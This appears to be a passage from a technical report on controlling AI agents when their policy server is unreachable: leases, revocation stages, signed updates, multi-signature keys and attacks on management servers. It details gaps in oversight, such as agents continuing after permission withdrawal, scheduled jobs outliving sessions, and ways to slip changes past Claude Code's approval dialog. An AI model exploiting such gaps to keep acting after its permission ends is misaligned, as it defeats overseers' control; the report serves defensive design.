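- an air gap, where people carry every update in by hand

They ran three language models on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer, in a software environment with no network access. The models answered questions from a store of 950 passages. Of 300 questions, 100 had an answer in the store, 100 were on a topic the store covered but had no answer in the matching passage, and 100 were about articles left out of the store.

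The model with 3 billion parameters answered 75 of the 100 answerable questions correctly, typically in 22 seconds. A model with 7 billion parameters also got 75 right but took 50 seconds. Both declined nearly all the questions about missing articles. They did much worse on unanswerable questions about a familiar topic, of which the smaller model declined 66% and the larger 71%. These figures come from one device, one family of models and one set of questions, and the marking was lenient (an answer counted if it contained the right phrase). They still show that a local system can be useful for long periods without a server. The drawback of letting it continue is that an offline user has no easy way to identify wrong answers.

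### What happened when robotaxis stopped

Many driverless taxis stalled at once in San Francisco and Wuhan. They depended on remote help, not on a policy server, but a car that waits for remote staff to confirm a manoeuvre resembles an agent that checks with a server before each action.

On 20 December 2025, nearly a third of San Francisco lost power. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. A rush of requests created a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out cellular networks. An analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out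 that some of the stalled cars were blocking others, so staff may have to free them in a particular order.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software didn't appear to have failed. He blamed an "operational management failure", because Waymo couldn't help so many cars at once, and thought it should have suspended the service sooner. Waymo says it adopted the confirmation requests out of caution when its fleet was small. It has since given the cars more information about power failures so that they can cross such junctions more decisively.

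More than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in traffic in Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan* (2026). Some passengers were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road. Local media reported that some people were trapped for nearly two hours, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. The police reported no injuries.

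The police said only that the cause was a system failure. A commentary on a Chinese news site, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), says that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud, which triggered a "minimum risk" rule that made them stop where they were. If that is right, the cars failed closed as designed, and the result was dangerous. The commentary reports several collisions in which cars behind couldn't stop in time. It also says that a draft national standard, completed in June, requires a driving system to handle the situation locally when communication is unstable or remote help fails.

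China suspended permission for robotaxis for several months and lifted the suspension in July, according to San Vicente (2026) in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents*.

Stopping is therefore safe only if the machine can reach a safe state by itself. For a car, that means pulling over, which Waymo eventually told its fleet to do. A coding agent halfway through changing a company database should finish or undo the change before it stops, because a half-changed database may be worse than either version. The stalls also matter for deciding how much capacity a policy server needs. An emergency can make many machines request help at once, and a server that answers too slowly has much the same effect as a broken link.

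### How much a lease limits the damage

A lease limits how long an agent can act under outdated rules, but the agent must stop when the lease runs out.

Suppose an agent takes v actions a second and holds a lease that lasts L seconds. If the employer withdraws the permission w seconds after the last renewal, the agent can continue for the remaining L − w seconds and take

v × (L − w) actions.

The exposure is largest when the withdrawal comes immediately after a renewal, because w is then close to zero, and it is at most v × L. If the withdrawal is equally likely at any moment, the average exposure is half of that.

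A lease can instead allow a fixed number of actions, n. If the agent has used k of them when the employer withdraws permission, it has n − k left, which can't be more than n. A faster agent uses up its allowance sooner but can't exceed it.

An agent that acts twice a second can take up to 2 × 3,600 = 7,200 actions after a withdrawal if its lease lasts an hour. With a lease of 50 actions, it can take at most 50, but it has to renew every 25 seconds. The table also gives the time the agent can work after the link fails.

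| Lease | Most actions after a withdrawal | Longest work after losing the link | Renewals while connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 actions | 50 | 25 seconds | 144 an hour |
| 1,000 actions | 1,000 | About 8 minutes | About 7 an hour |
| 1 hour | 7,200 | 1 hour | 1 an hour |
| 8 hours | 57,600 | 8 hours | 1 every 8 hours |

A lease long enough to keep the agent working through the flight also lets it take up to 57,600 actions after a withdrawal. The CAP theorem applies here too, because an agent working offline may be following outdated rules. A company with 10,000 such agents would have to process 400 renewals a second with 50-action leases, compared with about three with hourly leases.

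An employer can reduce the exposure while a laptop is connected by renewing the lease long before it expires. If an eight-hour lease is renewed every hour, a connected agent loses its permission within an hour of a withdrawal, after at most 7,200 actions. If the link fails, the agent can still work for at least seven hours. The larger exposure then applies only to offline laptops.

Leases that count actions also need an expiry date. An agent that takes ten actions a day would keep a 50-action lease for five days, long after the employer expected it to lapse. With both limits, the exposure is the smaller of n and v × L.

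The limit of v × L holds only if the agent stops when a renewal fails. Claude Code checks its settings every hour, but by default it keeps using its saved copy if a check fails, so an outdated policy can stay in force for as long as the connection is down. A local agent that did the same and took two actions a second could take 345,600 actions during a 48-hour weekend offline.

### "The Bureaucracy of Speed"

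Parakhin (2026), an engineer at the identity-management company Okta, derives the same two limits in the preprint *The Bureaucracy of Speed*. Parakhin compares agents that hold permissions with processors that hold copies of the same piece of memory. When one processor changes the memory, the others may go on reading old copies, and chip designers have several established ways to limit this. Parakhin matches four ways of withdrawing a permission to these methods and compares the four in a simulation.

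The simulation divides time into steps called ticks. In its main scenario, a sales agent takes 100 actions per tick, a message takes 5 ticks to arrive, and the server withdraws the agent's permission at the start. It counts the actions the agent takes after the withdrawal.

| Strategy | How the permission ends | Limit on unauthorised actions | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate notice | The server tells the agent and waits for it to confirm | Speed × network delay | 500 |
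| Timed lease | The permission expires after 60 ticks | Speed × lease length | 6,000 |
| Periodic check | The agent asks the server every 23 ticks | Speed × (network delay + checking interval) | 2,400 |
| Lease of 50 actions | The agent must renew after 50 actions | 50 | 50 |

Parakhin ran each case ten times and got the same count, since nothing in this scenario is random. The counts match the formulas because the program applies the same rules that the formulas describe. The match helps catch programming mistakes, but it isn't evidence about real agents or networks. The match for the periodic check is also less exact than it looks, because the calculation uses a network delay of 1 tick instead of the scenario's 5, which would give 2,800.

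The 120-fold gap between the two leases depends on the settings. A timed lease of half a tick would also have allowed 50 actions. In a second scenario, ten slower agents each had a one-in-two chance of acting at each tick. A 120-tick lease allowed 29.9 unauthorised actions on average, and a 60-action lease allowed 32.3. Counting actions has an advantage when agents are fast or their speed is unpredictable, and Parakhin recommends it for any agent that takes more than about ten actions a second.

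Immediate notice did best with the slower agents, at 14.9 actions, but it works only if the server can reach them. Parakhin notes that a single offline agent makes the server either wait indefinitely or continue without that agent's confirmation. A laptop would cause this problem whenever it was offline during a flight.

A limit on the number of actions treats all actions alike, so an attacker who controls the agent can choose the 50 most harmful, and deleting a company's database may take only one. The limit also applies to each permission separately, so an agent with 20 permissions and 50 actions on each could take 1,000 actions. The agent also keeps whatever it has already read, as Parakhin acknowledges.

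### When a withdrawal has taken effect

The formulas assume that the agent stops when its permission ends. In practice, a server may report a withdrawal as complete while part of the system is still acting on the old permission.

Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide a withdrawal into six stages:

1. The server records it.
2. The server puts a notice in the queue for sending.
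3. The receiving system acknowledges the notice.
4. The receiving system stores it.
5. Every gateway that checks the agent's calls starts to refuse them.
6. No further forbidden action takes effect during a set period.

To test the difference between the later stages, they set up 16 machines in Amazon's cloud. Eight were gateways in front of a file service and a database, and two receivers each passed notices to four of the gateways. They then blocked the path from one receiver to its gateways and left everything else working. That receiver acknowledged and stored each notice, so the server's records showed a successful delivery. Its four gateways went on accepting calls, and 112 of 225 calls took effect, compared with none when the path was open. The result was the same in all 30 rounds and in a repeat on a second set of machines.

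Liu and colleagues chose which gateways to cut off, and those gateways handled 112 of the calls, so 112 is not an estimate of how often withdrawals fail. The result shows that you can't tell from a delivery receipt whether a withdrawal worked. The researchers repeated the test with a live agent that chose its own actions. When the withdrawal reached the gateways, the agent made 31 more calls and all failed. When it didn't reach them, the agent made 344 more calls, and 145 of those changed a file or a database.

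Waiting for proof from every gateway doesn't work when a laptop is unreachable. Liu and colleagues point out that no protocol can force an unreachable gateway to learn of a change. A lease avoids this problem because it expires without a message. The employer can't shorten the wait, but can tell customers or investigators when the permission must have ended.

Even then, work that the agent started earlier may continue elsewhere. Before the flight, the agent might have scheduled a job on a company server to email a report at midnight. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, argue that such a job may still run after the agent's process has ended and its credentials have been cancelled. In their design, each service that could carry out the work must refuse anything that depends on the withdrawn permission and account for what it accepted earlier. If a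 service doesn't answer, the system reports the outcome as undetermined, not as a success. In their tests, which involved no outside services, cancellation alone didn't stop a scheduled action, but cancellation combined with refusal at the service did. An employer that relies on leases therefore also needs its own servers to check, when a job runs, that the permission behind it is still valid.

### A clock or counter the user can't reset

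An offline laptop has to determine by itself when its lease has run out, but a developer with administrator rights can set back an ordinary clock or restore an old copy of a file that counts actions.

The security chips in many laptops partly solve this problem. They can keep counters that only go up and a clock that software can move forward but not back. But the clock runs only while the chip has power, so an eight-hour lease could last for days on a laptop that is mostly switched off. A stricter design requires a new lease from the server after every restart, but then a laptop whose battery dies halfway through the flight can't be used for the rest of it. A lease can also limit the number of actions instead of the time, much as an offline licence can limit clock cycles. This needs no clock, but it works only if the count is in protected storage.

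Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested a related problem, old updates, on their Raspberry Pi. The updates were signed packs of documents for the model to consult, and a policy file sent the same way would face the same attacks. A basic check of signatures and hashes rejected three of their nine bad packs, including one with an altered passage. It accepted the other six, including an old pack, an expired one and one signed with a key that the publisher had withdrawn.

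A stricter check also required a higher version number than the last pack, a date that hadn't passed and a key that was still valid. It rejected all nine and took no longer, at about 4.5 milliseconds. The first version of this check mistakenly accepted a pack signed with the withdrawn key if the pack was labelled as using the current one, and the researchers corrected this after a review.

The expiry check depends on the device's clock. Without a trustworthy clock, the device can still use version numbers to reject an older pack, but it can't tell when somebody is withholding a newer one. The tests also assumed that an attacker can't reset the stored version number. Neither the expiry check nor the version check caught a pack with false content that had been signed with the publisher's own key. The model had answered all 30 targeted questions correctly before the device installed that pack,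 but afterwards it got none right and gave the planted answer to 14.

The regimes in their study also affect how long a lease has to be. A machine that synchronises every night can use a lease of a day or two. If people carry updates to an air-gapped machine once a month, its lease has to last at least a month, and the rule-maker has to accept that a withdrawal may take that long. Shorter leases would require more visits.

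### Which actions should stop

The right default depends on what the agent is about to do. Let p be the chance that the employer has withdrawn the permission during the break, H the harm from acting anyway, and C the cost of wrongly refusing. Stopping is the better choice when

p × H > (1 − p) × C.

Suppose a refusal on the flight costs $500 in lost work and leaking the customer records would cost $2 million. The agent should then stop if the chance of a withdrawal is more than about 1 in 4,000. If it is only editing a draft, and the worst result is $50 of rework, it should carry on unless the chance is above about 90%. These figures are invented, and real employers will rarely know the chance of a withdrawal. That chance also rises sharply when the person who could have cut the link has a reason to want the old rules, so an average from ordinary outages would be misleading.

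| Action while the policy server is out of reach | If it goes ahead under old rules | If it stops | Sensible default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a draft or running tests on the laptop | Little harm, easily undone | Lost work | Carry on |
| Reading customer records or the secrets folder | A leak that nobody can undo | Delay | Stop when a short lease ends |
| Sending data or money outside the company | Often permanent harm to others | Delay | Stop at once |
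| Deleting files or changing a live database | May be permanent | Delay | Stop, after finishing or undoing the current step |
| Reading a hospital scan that a doctor will check | Possibly an outdated model or threshold | Patients wait | Carry on for a long lease, with a warning to the doctor |
| Driving a car in traffic | Risk from outdated instructions | Risk from a stationary car | Carry on to a safe place, then stop |

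Stopping is usually the safer default when the harm from continuing would be permanent, fall on people who had no say, or take only a few actions. Continuing is safer when stopping would endanger someone or when the work can be undone. Some of the most harmful actions, such as emailing out a file, need a network connection, so an agent that is fully offline can't take them. For those actions, the default matters mostly when the system is online but can't reach the policy server.

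Parakhin also suggests immediate notice for financial operations and leases for bulk updates to customer records. But immediate notice is a poor choice for an agent that is often offline. It is better for the agent to refuse payments whenever the server doesn't answer, which loses little because a payment needs a connection anyway.

Separate defaults help only if the enforcement point can recognise each type of action, but a test script can hide a deletion. If tests run offline on a copy of the files and the agent cannot reach the originals, the enforcement point does not need to interpret the script. The employer also has to choose the defaults and sign them with the rest of the policy before the laptop goes offline.

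## What an attacker who takes the policy server can do, and what limits it

A laptop that checks signatures accepts any validly signed policy, whoever produced it. An attacker who takes over the policy server can reach every laptop in the company, instead of having to break into each one to change what its agent may do.

An attacker may take over by logging in with an administrator's stolen password and editing the rules on the ordinary web page, breaking into the computer that stores the rules and sends them out, or stealing the policy signing key. A signature check stops an attacker who controls only that computer, but not one who has the key, or one who has a stolen login if the server automatically signs whatever an administrator saves.

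### Four kinds of damage

The attack hardest to notice is loosening the rules. If the attacker deletes the ban on the secrets folder, the agents keep working as before and employees have no reason to complain, so the change can go unnoticed for a long time. The attacker still needs a second step, such as hidden instructions in a document, to make an agent read the folder.

Harmful instructions do their damage directly. Many management servers can do more than set rules. They can install programs, run scripts or erase disks.

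An attacker can also stop every machine at once, by sending a policy that forbids everything or by refusing to renew leases. If the agents fail closed, an attacker can stop the machines without breaking into the server, by flooding it with traffic until it stops answering. If laptops hold one-hour leases that expire at evenly spread times, and each renews only at expiry, about half stop within 30 minutes and the rest within the hour. If the agents fail open, the flood only leaves them on their old rules. An employer may choose to fail closed because staff might disconnect deliberately, but that choice also makes its server a more attractive target for extortion.

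An attacker could also misuse an emergency channel to cause this kind of harm. EHV, the design that filters a model's output inside a TEE, has a signal that forces every agent to repeat its attestation immediately. Sharma points out that an attacker who could send it repeatedly would keep the agents busy with checks, so the design accepts it only from the authority that signs policies, and at most once every half period, which is 30 seconds in the medical example.

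The fourth harm is that the attacker can read what the machines report. A server that approves each action receives the names of the files, the recipients and the times. The shared ledger that Kaptein and colleagues propose would also let the attacker find out which agents have handled the most sensitive data. Signatures don't prevent this, because the attacker isn't changing anything. The remedy is to collect less data. For example, a server that only renews leases receives little information beyond which laptops are in use.

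| Harm | Attacker controls the server, but the signing keys are elsewhere | Attacker also has the signing keys |
|---|---|---|
| Loosening the rules | Can only hold back stricter rules until the old ones expire | Yes |
| Sending harmful instructions | No, if machines refuse unsigned instructions | Yes |
| Stopping every machine | Yes, if they fail closed | Yes |
| Reading reports | Yes, unless the reports are encrypted for someone else | Yes |

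### Stryker, LiteLLM and CrowdStrike

The clearest recent attack of this kind hit Stryker, an American medical equipment maker, on 11 March 2026, though it didn't target AI systems. According to Security Affairs' *Attack on Stryker’s Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware*, the intruder took over an administrator's account and used it to create a new account with the highest privileges. The intruder then used the erase command in Intune, Microsoft's service for managing company devices, to wipe nearly 80,000 devices in three hours.

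That figure comes from one unnamed source, who spoke to the news site BleepingComputer. MassDevice (2026) reports that the attackers claimed more than 200,000. The method is better supported than the number. A week after the attack, CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, cited the attack in an alert that urged organisations to secure their device-management systems against misuse of legitimate management software. Microsoft and Stryker contributed to the alert.

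Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) describe disruption to orders, manufacturing and shipping. Hospitals rescheduled some operations because personalised implants arrived late, although Stryker's products kept working. The company first said it had found no malware, but corrected this on 23 March, saying the intruder had used a malicious file to run commands and hide, though the file couldn't spread. Stryker told regulators on 9 April that its manufacturing was fully operational again.

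A company that adopts device management to protect Claude Code's rules from its own developers then also has a server that may be able to erase every laptop.

A case closer to AI is LiteLLM, a gateway that lets programs call hundreds of language models through one interface. A company that runs it usually stores its keys to those models in it. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI, the public library from which developers install Python software. The code stole passwords and keys. FutureSearch (2026), the company that first reported the code to PyPI, found that it also spread to Kubernetes clusters, which are groups of servers that run programs together.

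LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that the project ran automatically when it built new releases. OSV's *Malicious code in litellm (PyPI)* (2026) reports that Google's open-source security team reached the same conclusion. The maintainers say the packages were available for about 40 minutes, while NHS England Digital (2026), which runs technology for England's health service, says nearly three hours.

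Customers who ran LiteLLM's official packaged version were not affected, because it uses fixed versions of its components and didn't pick up the new release. Keeping keys on a gateway instead of on laptops prevents a hijacked agent from reading them, but as this attack showed, anyone who gets malicious code onto the gateway can take them all.

The third incident was an accident and did not involve AI. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers that ran its software. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million of them crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many machines crashed again at every restart, and technicians had to repair them by hand. In its review, the company explained that the file expected 21 inputs and the program supplied 20, so the program read past the end of its data. A fault in CrowdStrike's checking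 tool had let the file through, and the company had sent it to all its customers at once.

### The Update Framework

The policy server should not hold a key that can sign new policies, since an attacker may break into it. The signing key can be kept in a hardware security module, a device that signs data without revealing the key. The module must also be unreachable from the server or require a person's approval to sign. Otherwise, an attacker who controls the server could use the module to sign a new policy without obtaining the key.

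The server has to assure laptops every day that their policy is still current, which is difficult if the key is kept elsewhere. The Update Framework, an open design for software updates that grew out of work Samuel, Mathewson, Cappos and Dingledine published in 2010, solves this by dividing the job among four roles with separate keys. It can distribute a policy file in the same way as a program.

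- The *root* file lists the keys for every role and how many signatures each role needs. People keep its keys offline and rarely use them.
- The *targets* file lists each approved policy with its length and hash. Its keys can also stay offline, because people use them only when a policy changes.
- The *snapshot* file gives the current version number of the targets file, or of each one if there are several.
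- The *timestamp* file points to the latest snapshot and expires quickly, for example after a day. The server renews it automatically, so its key has to be online.

When the laptop looks for new rules, it goes through these steps.

1. It starts from the root file that the employer installed when it set up the laptop, and looks for a newer one. Each new root file needs enough signatures from the old root keys as well as the new ones, so a thief can't simply introduce different keys.
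2. It downloads the timestamp file and checks its signature and expiry date. It also checks that the version number isn't lower than the last one it accepted.
3. It downloads the snapshot that the timestamp names and makes the same checks.
4. It downloads the targets file, counts the valid signatures and checks the version and the expiry date.
5. It downloads the policy, and applies it only if its length and hash match the targets file.

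If a check fails, the laptop keeps its current policy and reports the problem. The version numbers protect against rollback, so an attacker can't replay last year's policy. The expiry dates limit how long an attacker can hide a newer policy. In the table, the timestamp expires after a day, the snapshot after a week and the targets file after three months.

| What the thief has, besides the server | Worst result for the rules |
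|---|---|
| No keys | Laptops stay on old rules for up to a day before they can tell |
| Timestamp key | The same for up to a week |
| Timestamp and snapshot keys | The same for up to three months |
| Those two and enough targets keys | Any policy the thief likes, until the employer replaces the keys |
| Enough root keys | The thief can replace every other key and lock the employer out |

An attacker can also use rollback protection against the employer. A thief with the right keys could sign a policy numbered 999,999,999, and laptops would then reject the employer's genuine version 42 as old. To allow recovery, the framework has laptops discard their stored version numbers when a new root file replaces the timestamp or snapshot keys.

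Dividing the work among people also helps. One employee can write a rule, others can review and sign it, and a third group can run the server that distributes it. Sharma's EHV divides the work in a similar way, and independent systems check the enforcement software's records. Sharma claims that a break-in to the enforcement software would therefore stop the agents and not produce false policies or hide evidence. The claim that the agents would stop is optimistic, because Sharma also says that an attacker who runs code inside the TEE would compromise the output filter. Such an attacker could ignore the real policy without needing a false one. The independent auditors might not notice, since the compromised software writes the records they check.

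The Update Framework can't force a hostile server to respond, so fail-closed laptops still stop once their timestamp expires. It also can't verify that signed content is true. When Feretzakis and Papaspyridis signed false content with the publisher's own key, their strict check of versions and dates accepted it.

### How much several signatures help

The number of signatures a role requires can make a large difference. Suppose the employer's policy needs one signature, and the key has a 5% chance of theft in a given year. The employer then gives keys to five people and requires signatures from any three. If each key has an independent 5% chance of theft, the chance that a thief gets at least three is

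10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00116,

or about 0.12%. The first term covers the ten ways to lose exactly three keys, and the others cover losing four or five. The risk has fallen more than fortyfold. If the employer gave out five keys and accepted any one of them, the risk would rise to 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

The calculation assumes that key thefts are independent, but five signers may all use the same sign-in system, the same brand of hardware key or the same screen to read what they are signing. In the table below, each key still has a 5% chance of theft, but part of that chance comes from a shared weakness that exposes all five keys together.

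| Part of each key's 5% risk that is shared | Chance that a thief gets at least three keys |
|---|---|
| None | 0.12% |
| 0.5 percentage points | 0.6% |
| 1 percentage point | 1.1% |
| 2.5 percentage points | 2.5% |
| All 5 percentage points | 5% |

Even a small shared weakness accounts for most of the remaining risk. If one flaw has a 1% chance of exposing all five keys, adding a sixth or seventh signer hardly helps. Giving the signers different equipment helps more.

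Shared weaknesses do occur. In 2017 researchers found that a widely used software library in Infineon's security chips generated weak keys, and Estonia had to suspend the certificates on about 760,000 identity cards. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, whose wallet needed several people's signatures. They tampered with the web interface the signers used and got them to approve a transfer that looked routine, without stealing any of their keys.

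Device management has a simpler form of this defence. CISA advises companies to require a second administrator's approval before Intune erases devices, runs scripts or makes other sensitive changes. But the intruder at Stryker reportedly created a new administrator account, and an intruder who can do that may also be able to create the second approver. Microsoft's guidance, quoted in TechTarget's *CISA urges companies to bolster Microsoft Intune systems after Stryker cyberattack*, extends this approval to changes in administrators' roles. Even that fails if the attacker controls the identity system that both approvers use. Unit 42, which investigated the breach, listed Stryker's identity system, Entra ID, among the affected systems in *Stryker Corporation Partner and Customer Connections to the Stryker Environment* (2026).

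CISA's other main recommendation limits the damage an attacker can do with a single account. An administrator's role can specify which actions the administrator can take, and on which devices. If each administrator can erase only the 500 laptops in one office, a stolen login puts only those laptops at risk of being erased.

Requiring more signatures also slows down urgent changes. If each of the five signers has an 80% chance of being reachable within an hour, the chance that at least three are is about 94%, so in roughly one emergency in 17 the employer couldn't withdraw a permission within the hour. A single signature from any of the five would almost always be available.

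An employer could require one signature to tighten a rule and three to loosen it. This protects well against a thief who wants the secrets folder, but a thief who wants to stop the company from working needs only one key, since forbidding everything counts as tightening. Chandra and colleagues, who deal with the same conflict in their licences for AI agents, suggest splitting the signing key among representatives of the people affected, a regulator or an escrow agent. They also argue that a halt should be a pause followed by a review, partly because an instant kill switch would invite manipulation. In the laptop example, a single-signature restriction could lapse after a day unless two more people confirmed it.

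### Public logs and staged release

If thieves obtain enough keys, the employer can only hope to notice quickly. A transparency log, which is a public list of every policy issued, helps with that. The operator can add entries to the log but can't change or remove them without detection. The laptop refuses any policy that isn't in the log, so a thief has to publish a false policy before any laptop will apply it. The employer watches the log and raises the alarm if it finds an entry it didn't make.

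The log's operator hashes each entry, combines the hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash covers everything. To show a laptop that a policy is in a log of a million entries, the server sends only about 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. The laptop recomputes the top hash from the policy and those hashes. A similar short proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's.

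Website certificates already work this way, and since 2018 Chrome has rejected new public certificates that aren't in such logs. A dishonest operator could still show laptops one version of the log and the employer another. Independent witnesses prevent this by comparing versions and signing the top hash. The log can store just the policy's hash, so it doesn't have to reveal the name of a sensitive folder. An employer will spot a hash it didn't create, but an outsider can't tell from a hash whether the policy is harmful.

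Staged release would have greatly reduced the damage from the CrowdStrike failure. With staged release, a supplier sends an update to a small group of machines first, waits, and continues only if those machines keep working. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the machines that crashed and waited two hours, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. Keeping a log or requiring several signatures wouldn't have prevented the failure, because the company itself had issued the file and believed it was sound.

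Staged release is a weaker defence against an attacker on the server, who can skip the stages. The laptops can enforce the stages instead. Each could calculate its own waiting time from its serial number and the policy's version, so that 1% accept a new policy at once and the others follow over a day. The server couldn't shorten the wait. Withdrawing a policy urgently would then also take a day, unless the employer let extra signatures override the wait. Staging also mainly catches policies that break something, and a policy that allows access to the secrets folder causes no crashes in the first group.

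Claude Code's server settings apply uniformly to everyone in the organisation, according to Anthropic, so administrators can't yet roll out a change group by group. They can try a change on a test machine first, but once they save it in the server settings, it reaches every connected laptop within about an hour.

### The approval dialog in Claude Code

Claude Code has one defence that relies on the laptop's user, who must approve any settings from the server that could run commands or redirect traffic. An interactive session shows the user what the settings would do and asks for approval. If the user refuses, the program exits. Approval is required for hooks and other settings that execute commands, network proxies, and several settings that weaken the sandbox. It is also required for a change to the address where activity records are sent, which an attacker could use to collect them.

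The program remembers an approval and asks again when the relevant settings change. An attacker who adds a malicious hook therefore triggers the dialog on every laptop with an interactive session. If each of 500 developers independently had a 1% chance of reporting a suspicious dialog, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. The dialog is better at detecting the attack than stopping it, because many developers will approve the hook before anyone responds to a report. They have no easy way to tell a genuine new hook from a malicious one, and they can't use the tool if they refuse.

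An automated run can't show the dialog, so it applies the settings for that run without asking. If a company uses Claude Code in scheduled jobs on its servers, those jobs would run the attacker's commands straight away. Until version 2.1.207, an automated run also recorded the settings as approved, so later interactive sessions on the machine never asked about them.

Permission rules aren't among the triggers that Anthropic lists, so deleting the ban on the secrets folder would apparently raise no dialog. Standing instructions to the model aren't listed either, though they needed approval before version 2.1.260. Anthropic removed that requirement because the instructions are text, not commands, and the permission checks still apply. This reasoning holds if an honest administrator sent the permissions, but an attacker who controls the server can send an instruction to upload certain files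 together with a rule that permits the upload. The model might refuse, but the permission check wouldn't stop the upload.

### Rules the server can't loosen

The laptop can also hold a fixed minimum set of restrictions that the server can add to but not remove. The agent may take only actions that both this local minimum and the server's policy allow. If the minimum forbids reading the secrets folder, no policy an attacker sends can let an agent read it, as long as the agent goes through the enforcement point.

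Chandra and colleagues apply the same idea to computing power. In their proposed system, a chip would have a safety ceiling, and an agent's budget would be the smaller of that ceiling and the amount it had earned through public support. Someone who stole the licence key could start an agent that the public had voted against, but couldn't raise its budget above the ceiling.

Software that reads rules from several sources doesn't always guarantee a minimum level of restriction. Unless administrators have chosen to merge the sources, Claude Code ignores most of the device's own managed rules when its server sends any setting. An attacker who controls the server can therefore disable those rules, which an administrator might also do by mistake. A few locks still apply, including those on the sandbox's list of permitted destinations.

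This kind of minimum doesn't prevent an attacker from stopping every machine, because the server can always tighten the policy further. The employer can add a second fixed set, F, of harmless actions that the server can't forbid. The agent may then do anything in F, plus anything that both L and S allow. A hospital might put reading scans for a doctor's review in F, so that neither an attacker nor a supplier in a billing dispute could switch it off. This deliberately gives up some control, because the supplier then can't withdraw a model that turns out to misread scans.

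Every fixed rule takes a lot of work to correct. In Sharma's vincristine example, the regulator cuts the maximum dose from 1.5 to 0.75. If the local minimum caps the dose at 1.5, the server can lower the cap to 0.75 within a minute. But if the local minimum sets the cap at 0.75 and the regulator later restores the old dose, the server can't raise it, and patients get too little until somebody updates each machine. If a technician needs 15 minutes per machine, updating 10,000 machines takes 2,500 hours.

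An update sent over the network would be faster, but whoever controls the update could change the minimum. The update has to use different keys from the daily policy and should require more signatures. The minimum should be short and contain only rules that the employer doesn't expect to change. A ban on reading the password store is a good candidate, but a list of permitted websites is likely to be out of date within months.

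### What would show how well these defences work

The best test would be a rehearsal on a copy of the company's systems. Independent testers would get full control of the policy server, then one signer's key, then two, and so on. The company would record how many machines accepted looser rules or harmful commands, how many stopped, how long staff took to notice, and how long recovery took, including replacing the root keys. Repeating the exercise with and without logs, staged release and a local minimum would show what each adds.

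The benefit of multiple signatures depends on how often real thieves get several keys together, which a rehearsal can't show. Incident reports could show this if they recorded how many accounts or keys the intruder held and whether one weakness exposed them all. For Stryker, the most useful facts would be whether erasing devices required a second approval and whether the intruder's new administrator account could have given it.
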